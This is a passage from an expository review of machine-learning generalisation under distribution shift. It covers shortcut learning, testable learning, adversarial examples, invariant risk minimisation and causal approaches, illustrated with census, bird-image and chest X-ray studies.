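The theorem takes the features as given, and a grue-speaker would supply different ones. It also assumes that the truth is sparse, which is plausible for some tabular data but not for photographs described by their pixels. A subspace helps only if a few weighted sums of pixels are enough to tell cats from dogs, and nobody has shown that they are. Large networks also pose a problem for bounds based on uniform guarantees for a whole class. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models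 that fit their training data exactly.

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census data. They trained models on about 81,000 Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on about 59,000 Texans. The data had 711 columns for each person, and a penalty on the size of the weights controlled how many columns a model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts high and low earners equally.

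| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A model with 102 columns does about as well as one with 702 on held-out Californians, but more than nine points better on Texans. Beyond about 100 columns, the models began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time, not in combination, and didn't know which ones the true rule uses. Part of the drop on Texans may also come from columns for categories found only in California, which were zero for every Texan.

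Checking the overlap is difficult in general. A developer can see which features the learned rule uses, but A also contains the features of the true rule, which the developer is still trying to learn. To be safe, they would have to compare the learned rule's features in combination with every other small set of features, and a harmless change to one pixel would make that check fail. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining afterwards why a model worked on the new source than for guaranteeing beforehand that it will.

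The theorem does not cover some changes even when the relevant feature is known. Children learn to count one, two, three and four objects separately and then grasp that adding one object always leads to the next number. *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) studies learners that must generalize this way, from easy cases to harder ones without limit. Counting is as sparse as a task can be, because it depends on a single feature, the number of objects. But that number goes beyond the range seen in training, and the weight ratio is zero. Chang and Bisk propose that a learner should look at how its best rule changes from one level of difficulty to the next and continue that progression. This replaces the assumption of overlap with the assumption that each level leads to the next in the same way.

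### Learners that may refuse

Another way to deal with unknown overlap is to let the learner return no rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that testing directly whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their learner runs a test that needs fewer samples on unlabelled inputs from the new source. It returns a rule only if the inputs pass, and that rule very probably has low error on the new source. The test must pass with high probability when the inputs in both sources have the same distribution, so the learner can't reject every time.

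One such test compares the average of each feature, and of products of a few features, between the new inputs and the training distribution. If these averages differ much, the learner refuses to predict. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough of the averages match, two polynomials that give similar values on the training source also give similar values on the new one. This works for any type of rule that simple polynomials approximate well enough. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends such guarantees to neural networks.

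In their basic version, these methods still assume that one rule in the class is right in both sources. In the more general version, the guarantee gets worse as λ grows, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. The efficient methods also need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as the bell curve. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an assumption of this kind is probably necessary, because without one the task is at least as hard as a famous unsolved learning problem, even for rules that just compare a weighted sum with a threshold. For those rules, the difficulty disappears if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new source.

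The 2026 paper also covers learners that refuse individual inputs instead of a whole source, and proves that the two tasks are equally hard up to a reasonable amount of extra computation. Refusing individual inputs is more useful when only some of them are strange. If half the new photos have a red corner pixel and half a yellow one, the learner can label the red ones and refuse the rest. But if its class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour", it has to refuse nearly all the yellow ones, including photos that clearly show a cat.

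## Why do models learn cues that later fail?

Networks often learn to recognise an animal by its background instead of its shape, so they can fail when the background changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. The paper calls this shortcut learning, where a rule does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails elsewhere.

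### How a shortcut wins

Suppose a family album has 1,000 photos, half of cats and half of dogs. 95% of the cats are indoors and 95% of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the album right. In another album, where 95% of the cats are outdoors and 95% of the dogs indoors, it gets 5% right. A classifier that recognises the animals would get everything right in both albums, but training can easily produce the other one:

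1. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label. It raises the probability that the network gives to the correct labels, whatever the network bases that probability on.
2. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, in line with the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured. Here the background is probably the simpler cue.
3. The simple cue then weakens the pressure to learn the other one. With the usual log loss, each photo pushes the network towards a cue that fits it, with a strength equal to the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. At the start that is 0.5 per photo, so the album pushes towards recognising animals with a total strength of 500. Once the network gives 95% to whatever the background suggests, the 950 typical photos push with 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each. The total is 95, less than a fifth of what it was.
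4. A large network can deal with the exceptions by memorising them. It then gets every training photo right, but still judges new photos largely by their background.

A simple model with two inputs, one for the animal and one for the background, would come to rely on the animal if it trained for long enough, because errors on the exceptions, where the background is misleading, would keep shifting its weights towards the animal. Without any exceptions, the training signal for recognising animals would shrink to nothing as the network grew more confident in its predictions from the background.

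Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of this kind but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over either of these rules.

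Recent work supports the idea that the cues compete. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the shortcut eventually suppresses the intended cue in a simple nonlinear model. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that no single layer was responsible for the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing the intended cue.

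*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is still no agreed definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes that a spurious cue adds information about the label beyond what the core cue provides during training, but not in use. This definition fits blurry photos, where the background helps to settle doubtful cases, but not the album, where the animal alone determines the label and so the background adds nothing. The evolutionary paper instead compares two cues by how the model does on examples where they conflict, which works for both the blurry photos and the album.

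### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Among the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. The table shows the average accuracy, with each of the four combinations of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set, and the accuracy for the worst combination.

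| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group method, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group method, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass, the ordinary network performed much like a classifier that uses only the background, which would average 95% accuracy and get every conflicting picture wrong. After 300 passes, it got all the training pictures right, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of the new pictures in the worst group wrong. We would expect this if it had memorised many of the exceptions. But the background may not explain the whole gap, because fewer than a quarter of the training birds were waterbirds, and a network that favoured the more common label would also do badly on them.

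The group method requires a label for the background as well as for the bird, and minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. After 300 passes through the training data it had limited success, because a network that fits every training picture has no error left to reduce in any group. On a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the method made no difference until Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

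Later work found that accuracy depends on which exceptions are in the training data, as well as on their share. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained networks on small selections of the bird pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% when the pictures were chosen at random, and 63.7% when they were chosen at random but with a larger share of conflicting pictures. With the same mix of groups, however, a selection of difficult pictures gave only 52.2%, while a selection of easy ones gave 64.0%.

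Models that weren't trained on this dataset show the effect too. *SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that accept images on the bird pictures, without training them on the task, and all of them had a significant accuracy gap linked to the background. But some of the errors may occur because a bird pasted onto a forest looks odd. More generally, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best remedies on one such benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure how good a remedy is. They advise choosing a remedy using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

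### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated a shortcut that nobody had planted. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on these two collections combined. A network trained on both collections achieved a higher AUC than that, but only when it was also tested on both combined.

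| Test scans | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network's combined score of 0.931 overstated how well it could find pneumonia anywhere, because much of that score came from telling the hospitals apart. In Indiana it scored 0.815, which was about as good as its score within Mount Sinai and better than its score within the NIH. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore poor evidence of a failure on unfamiliar scans, though people usually cite it as one.

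The scans made this easy. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of them, partly from details such as the markers that technicians place on the image. That shows only that a network *could* use the hospital, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% always had pneumonia overall. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test scans. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on the combined test scans rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. (The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its scans showed pneumonia.)

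Knowing which hospital a scan came from can help predict pneumonia. The same shadow on a scan is more likely to be pneumonia where the disease is more common, just as a fever is more likely to be flu during an epidemic, so a forecaster who knows the hospital should take it into account. But doctors want to know what the scan itself adds, and the rates a model learned from its training hospitals may not apply at a new one.

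Current models also use other diseases as shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that edits a healthy X-ray to show one chosen disease. Adding one disease also changed the tested models' predictions for the others. In one large model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the tested diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be correct, because the tool often enlarged the heart when used to add something else. Training a model on both edited and real scans largely removed the shortcut and improved its AUC for five of six diseases on scans from elsewhere. But the new model tended to miss a disease when another was present, because each edited scan had only one added disease. Models trained on much larger collections also still did better on outside scans.

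### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sometimes training favours no particular cue, and chance decides which one a model learns. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test photographs, but the standard deviation was more than two points on pixelated versions. Similarly, the accuracy of models that detect eye disease varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

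D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* and illustrate it with epidemics. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of people are infected at the peak with the first pair of rates and only about 9% with the second.

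This is hard to notice because a developer normally releases one model. All 50 score equally well on held-out data, so the one released may be among the worst on pixelated images. Comparing several versions on a stress test reveals the problem, but only if someone has thought of the right test.

### Patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples are a harder case for the structure assumption. Someone computes a change to a photo of a cat that is too small for people to notice, and the network now labels it a dog. One might conclude that the network had learned meaningless quirks of its training photos. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested that idea on a collection of photographs with ten categories:

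1. Take each photo and pick a category at random, such as "dog" for a photo of a cat.
2. Change the photo imperceptibly until a trained network calls it a dog.
3. Label the altered photo "dog". To a person, most of the resulting collection is simply mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this collection and test it on ordinary photos with their correct labels.

The new network got about 63% of the ordinary photos right, compared with 10% for guessing. It seems to have learned from the invisible changes, which must therefore resemble something in real photos of dogs. A few visible traces of dogs might have slipped in with the changes, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which all the photos of one category got the same wrong label. Relying on visible shapes would then have produced wrong answers, but the network still got about 44% right.

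These patterns satisfy most of the structure assumption, because they are related to the labels, networks can learn them, and they predict the labels of new photos from the same source. In Vapnik's terms, they are a real dependence but not the desired one. They stop predicting the label when someone deliberately alters a photo. Spelda and Stritecky cite the experiment to support the stronger claim that such patterns very probably exist only in the training and test data. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because its test photos came from the same collection as its training photos.

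The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that the patterns may be artefacts of the way a network processes images. A lens flare is an artefact of a camera, and although nothing in the scene has its shape, we can use it to work out roughly where the sun is. Similarly, a siren seems to drop in pitch as it passes, and someone who understands why can use the drop to work out its speed. So if the patterns are artefacts, we needn't ignore them, but we would have to know how they arise before relying on them. Scientists can't tell from predictive success alone whether to treat such a pattern as a discovery.

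There are several rival explanations. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. A network trained on them learned nothing that helped with ordinary photos, so some adversarial examples are simply errors. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. This counts against the view that the patterns are features of the world that any good learner would find. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis proposed in 2025 that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another, and adversarial changes exploit the interference.

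None of this explains away the 44%, so Ilyas and colleagues' result still holds. It remains unclear how many adversarial examples work this way, and whether the patterns come more from the photographs or from the networks.

### A fault of the algorithm, or the best inference?

A classifier may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water around them. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether the algorithm has then failed or has drawn the best inference that its data support. They propose comparing it with their idealised learner, which weighs every program by its length given the information already available. If the idealised learner would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm might too. If it would make the same mistake, people must be relying on something that the classifier was never given, and the remedy is to identify and supply it.

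Nobody can run the idealised learner, but a rough calculation shows how its choice of rule for the family album depends on what it starts with. If it uses a background rule that is right 95% of the time, it needs about 286 more bits to record the 1,000 labels, whereas a rule that recognises the animals needs no extra bits. It should therefore favour the animal rule if describing that rule takes less than about 286 bits more than describing the background rule. A program that recognises cats is almost certainly longer than that if the learner starts with nothing, so it should favour the background rule. If the learner already has access to a good cat detector, pointing to it could take only a few dozen bits.

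The allowed difference grows with the number of photos if the share of exceptions stays the same, reaching about 28,600 bits for an album of 100,000. Without exceptions, it is zero for an album of any size.

By this reasoning, the algorithm didn't cause the failure on stars and moons, because location always agreed with the label in the training data. A convolutional network would have avoided that shortcut, but only because its designers built in an assumption that makes location hard to use. The algorithm is more likely to be responsible for the waterbird failures. Those networks had over 200 exceptions to learn from, and they probably already had a fair amount of information about birds because they started with weights from earlier training on other photographs. The group method's success doesn't prove this, however, because it also used labels for the background. A cleaner test would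 change only the algorithm and count the mistakes on pictures where bird and background conflict.

If the algorithm is the cause, one can change how it learns. Geirhos and colleagues mention modifying the loss to force a network to use all the available information, since the usual loss lets it stop at the first simple predictor. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. This works only if the first network learns the shortcut before the intended cue. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains just the last layer, which assumes that the earlier layers have learned both cues. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that neither assumption has a theoretical justification so far. In its own result, the shortcut suppresses the intended cue, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

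If the data are at fault, a better algorithm won't help, and someone has to add information by, for example, collecting photos of cats outdoors, balancing the rate of pneumonia across hospitals in the dataset, or editing X-rays to separate diseases that usually occur together. Collecting more data from the same sources is less promising, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. The next section examines another option, training on several sources and keeping only the cues that work in all of them.

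For adversarial examples, training sets lack the information that a change too small to see doesn't turn a cat into a dog. Developers can supply it by adding altered photos with their original labels, which makes networks less likely to misclassify such photos.

Most of these remedies require someone to suspect the right cue, but the suspicion needn't be exact. In the experiment with celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with lipstick labels and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

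## Do causal relations carry over better than correlations?

The remedies for shortcuts mostly depend on someone suspecting the right cue. Many researchers hope that causality can identify reliable cues more generally. They propose that correlations vary with circumstances while the mechanisms behind them stay fixed. If farmers moved their cows to a beach, new photos would show no grass, but the cows would have the same shape. If the proposal is right, a learner that relied on fixed mechanisms would satisfy the persistence part of the structure assumption.

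### Sunshine, sweetness and flies

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. In a three-variable example adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), sunshine makes papayas sweeter, and sweetness attracts flies. Sunshine, sweetness and the number of flies are each measured as a difference from the average.

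- sunshine = noise with a variance of 10
- sweetness = sunshine + noise with a variance of 10
- flies = sweetness + noise with a variance of 1

An *intervention* replaces one or more of these rules. A stallholder who wraps the fruit so that flies can't smell it might replace the last rule with "flies = 0", which means that every papaya gets the average number of flies. An *environment* is a source of data that follows either the original rules or a version changed by interventions. Here, each market is an environment.

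The best prediction of sweetness from both measurements is 0.09 × sunshine + 0.91 × flies. It relies mostly on the flies because they track sweetness closely. The table compares its average squared error with that of a predictor that uses only sunshine.

| Market | Sunshine only | Sunshine and flies |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped fruit, as in training | 10 | 0.9 |
| Wrapped fruit, average number of flies on each | 10 | 18.3 |
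| Wrapping smeared with syrup, 20 extra flies on each | 10 | 348.8 |

The rule for sweetness is the same in all three markets, so the sunshine predictor does equally well in each. The other predictor can do arbitrarily badly, since there is no limit to how many flies the syrup attracts. But on ordinary unwrapped fruit, the sunshine predictor's error is eleven times as large as the other predictor's.

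### Finding causes by what stays the same

Direct causes predict the label in the same way in every environment, provided that no intervention changes the label's own rule. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact to search for causes:

1. Collect labelled data from several environments.
2. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether the label depends on those features in the same way in all environments, with the same spread of errors.
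3. Keep the sets that pass, and report only the features that all of them share.

The set of true direct causes passes with high probability, so a feature that every passing set contains is very probably a cause. The method doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions changed, but its basic version assumes that no hidden factor influences both the label and its causes.

Suppose we compare the unwrapped market with one that sells wrapped fruit from a sunnier region. The empty set fails because average sweetness differs, and any set that contains flies fails because of the wrapping. The only set that passes is sunshine alone, so the method correctly reports sunshine as a cause. But if the wrapped fruit had the usual amount of sunshine, the empty set would pass too. The passing sets would then have no feature in common, and the method would report no causes. According to *How Useful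 is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), this often happens in practice.

The method also needs a table with meaningful columns, but a photograph has only pixels. Even a table with 30 columns gives over a billion sets of columns to test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which lets a network compute its own features. Suppose 80% of cow photos from one country show a pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Developers usually shuffle such photos together, which discards the evidence that the link between cows and pastures varies.

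IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Among these, it chooses the features with the lowest total error. Suppose the first two noise variances are 10 in one market and 20 in another. With both measurements, the best weights for sunshine and flies are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first market but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. With sunshine alone, the best weight is 1 in both markets, so IRM drops the fly measurement. The earlier method can't handle these markets because the spread of errors differs between them even when predicting from the true cause.

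Checking the condition exactly is too hard for a large network, so the practical version adds a penalty. It minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²],

where the sum covers the training environments, Φ is the network's output and R_e is its error in environment e. The number w scales the output up or down. If the slope is zero in every environment, none of them would benefit from a slightly different scale. A larger λ puts more weight on this agreement and less on accuracy.

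Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape can get only 75% right. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Plain training therefore favours colour, which predicts the training labels better than shape does but is usually wrong in the test. In separate simulations with numerical data, IRM recovered the true causal weights more accurately than plain training in every set-up, usually by orders of magnitude.

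### Too few environments

The guarantee for IRM covers only linear models and requires many environments. With d inputs and r independent features to keep, it requires about d − r + d/r environments, or 100 for 100 inputs and 10 features. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear networks.

Two environments can mislead IRM. Suppose wasps like sweet fruit as much as flies do, but the wrapping hides the smell from wasps in one market and from flies in the other, so in each market one of the insects always appears in average numbers. The total of flies and wasps then tracks sweetness equally well in both markets. A predictor that uses sunshine and this total meets IRM's condition with an error of 0.9, so IRM selects it over one that uses sunshine alone. In a third market, where neither insect can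 smell the fruit, the selected predictor's error is 18.3.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that such predictors exist more generally. When there are few environments, a predictor can use changing features, meet the condition in every one of the environments and still have a lower error than the best truly invariant predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the penalty used in the practical version also makes it fail on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and shape is the changing one.

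In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, compared it and other specialised methods with plain training on several image collections and found that none was systematically better. Most of those collections don't contain a deliberate shortcut that reverses in the test, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out, so this result is weaker evidence against IRM than it seems. However, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods gave no consistent, significant gain over plain training on real medical images either, and only limited gains in some tests where the researchers had introduced realistic shifts themselves. In 2026, Kostin and colleagues still described plain training as often better on realistic tests.

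### Causes against all features

The methods may fail only because they don't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using published research to decide which variables were causes. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, income and voting. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

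In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models that used every feature were at least as accurate on new groups of people, within the margin of error, as models that used only causes of the label. Their accuracy also usually fell no more than that of the causes-only models when they moved to a new group, and often fell less. Adding effects of the label to its causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test this. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

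Some of these comparisons were very uneven. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt accepted only 5 of 7,491 features as causes. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer every time. The larger sets of arguably causal features make a fairer test, but models trained on them didn't beat models trained on all the features either.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposed causes were unstable. In the income data, for example, the link between income and place of birth changed a lot between groups, while many non-causal features had stable links. This suggests that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that hidden factors influenced both the features and the label. When Machlanski and colleagues simulated data in which the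 relation between the non-causal features and the label reversed, a predictor that used only the cause did better.

The reply explains the results well, but it makes the original advice harder to use. If someone has to check that a feature is stable before trusting it as a cause, calling it a cause gives little guidance about a place where nobody has collected labels. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory either, but they doubt that ordinary datasets meet its assumptions, which include having every direct cause among the features.

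For photographs, it isn't clear which features are causes. The animal determines what the camera records, so every pixel could be an effect of the label, and a predictor restricted to causes would have nothing to use. One could also say that the photo causes an annotator to write "cow". Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, report that machine-learning researchers have no consensus on the direction of causation. A cow detector needs a stable effect, such as the animal's shape, but causal direction alone doesn't distinguish stable effects from unstable ones.

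### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in the opposite direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They assume nothing about how an agent works, and prove that if it copes with many changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its surroundings.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must classify patients without visible symptoms as ill or healthy. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the best policy is to say "ill" whenever the chance of illness is above 50%. On one ward everyone has taken a drug, and on another everyone has the disease. We don't know how well the drug works, but we can ask the doctor about wards that mix the two groups. Suppose the doctor switches to "healthy" once patients who took the drug make up more than 62.5% of the ward.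 At that point half the ward must be ill. The infected group accounts for 37.5% of the ward, so ill patients who took the drug account for the other 12.5%. This means that 12.5/62.5 = 20% of the patients who took the drug are ill.

By asking about enough mixtures, one can recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect the outcome, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent makes small mistakes, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. The theorem has demanding conditions:

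- The agent must do well under a very large set of changes, namely every mixture of "local" interventions on any of the relevant variables. A local intervention changes a variable's value without consulting the others.
- The agent knows which change has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge.
- Its decision does not affect the surroundings that determine the outcome. Diagnosis qualifies, but steering a robot does not.
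- The best decision depends on how the surroundings behave, and their probabilities are not so finely balanced that some causes leave no trace in the agent's choices.

Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the third condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to agents whose decisions change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that can reach many goals.

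The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no learner can become robust in this sense without further assumptions. For example, data on sweetness and flies from one market don't show which causes the other. The theorem is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because a model can do well in a few new hospitals without being robust to every possible intervention.

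### Causal assumptions as prior knowledge

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some assumption beyond its data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that causal assumptions meet this need. According to the paper's own theorem, predictors that use "spurious" features fail in at least one environment, while a predictor that uses the causal features has the lowest possible worst-case error.

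Causal assumptions can play this part, but the theorem doesn't show that other assumptions can't. Its proof treats any feature with a stable relation to the label as causal, so much of the conclusion follows from the definition. For example, if nobody ever wrapped the fruit, flies would count as a cause of sweetness under this definition. Richens and Everitt's result is more informative because it doesn't build causality into the agent. They accept that other inductive biases may be enough for many real tasks, which involve fewer changes than their theorem requires.

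Whether causal knowledge improves accuracy depends on how large the changes are and how often they happen. In the papaya example, ignoring the flies lowers the average error only if more than about 52% of the fruit has plain wrapping. If the wrapping has syrup on it, wrapping 2.6% of the fruit is enough. A buyer who can't tolerate a very large mistake might ignore the flies even if syrupy wrapping is rarer than that.

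A few labels from the new market can help in choosing a model. Kostin and colleagues consider linear models trained on different sets of features that might be stable. In their skin cancer example, one set contains only causes, and another also contains a symptom that may or may not have shifted. They prove that the new labels can reliably identify the best model only if its error in the new setting is lower than the others' by at least roughly log(number of models)/(number of new labels). Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. When the differences are smaller, no method can reliably benefit from having the best model among the candidates.

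Without such labels, someone has to know what will stay the same. Kostin and colleagues stress that no amount of data from the old source can settle what that is. For example, the claim that sunshine sweetens papayas until 2030 and sours them afterwards fits the data from every market so far. Spelda and Stritecky make a similar objection to IRM, which has to assume a limit on how far environments can differ. That assumption is itself an induction, so using it to justify the model's predictions is circular.

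Someone who relies on causal knowledge therefore assumes that a mechanism will persist, rather than a correlation. This is often an improvement, because people know things about mechanisms that aren't in the training data. For example, they know that wrapping a papaya hides its smell without changing its sugar. But mechanisms can depend on local conditions. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller school classes may have improved results in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

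## How reliable are current models on unfamiliar inputs?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model on data from one known source and tested it on data from another, such as a second hospital or state. The largest current models learn from text and images collected across much of the web, so it is hard to be sure that an input is new to them. A drawing of a cow on a beach would have been unlike anything in an older collection of photographs, but the web probably contains many such drawings.

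### What counts as unfamiliar?

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) calls the meaning of "out-of-distribution" an important question that people often overlook. Even when the sources of the data are known, a new source is only a rough guide to whether an input is unfamiliar in a way that matters, because that depends partly on which features the model uses. For example, the sparsity theorem from Aaronson and colleagues implies that a yellow pixel in the corner of an image does no harm to a rule that ignores that pixel.

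Some tasks allow a clearer measure because their problems can be ranked by difficulty. Chang and Bisk rank problems by a number that can keep growing, such as the depth of nested brackets, so any level above those in the training data is certainly new to the model. They score the model by its *degradation*, a weighted average of its error rates at all the harder levels. Suppose a model trained on sums of up to ten digits gets 2% of 11-digit sums wrong, 10% of 12-digit sums and half of all longer ones. If 11-digit sums have a weight of 0.5 and each later level has half the weight of the one before, the degradation is 0.5 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 16%. Chest X-rays and photographs have no such scale, so researchers usually collect a second test set from another source and compare the scores.

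### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on test data from the training source also had higher accuracy on new test sets, and that the relation was close to a straight line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define this pattern in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They first convert each accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The pattern holds if the ratio between a model's converted accuracies on familiar and new data is nearly the same for every model. If the ratio is 2 to 1, a model that scores 97.7% on familiar data scores 84% on new data, and one that scores 84% on familiar data scores 69% on new data.

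Every model in this example does worse on the new data than on familiar data, but when a developer improves the score on familiar data, the score on new data also improves. Many people took this as evidence that shortcuts are uncommon in practice, because a shortcut should raise the score on familiar data and lower it on new data.

Models that score better on familiar data sometimes score worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collected cases of this from earlier research, including three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task models are known to solve with shortcuts. The paper attributes the reversal to severe differences between the new data and the old.

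Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the reversal is common but does not show up in averages. In this invented example, the second model does better than the first at the old hospital and on average at the new one, but it does worse for three quarters of the new patients.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 80% | 90% |
| New hospital, 750 patients in group A | 70% | 66% |
| New hospital, 250 patients in group B | 60% | 92% |
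| New hospital, all 1,000 patients | 67.5% | 72.5% |

To find such groups without knowing in advance who belongs to them, they developed a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models of different designs on the same data.
2. Record which of the new examples each model gets right.
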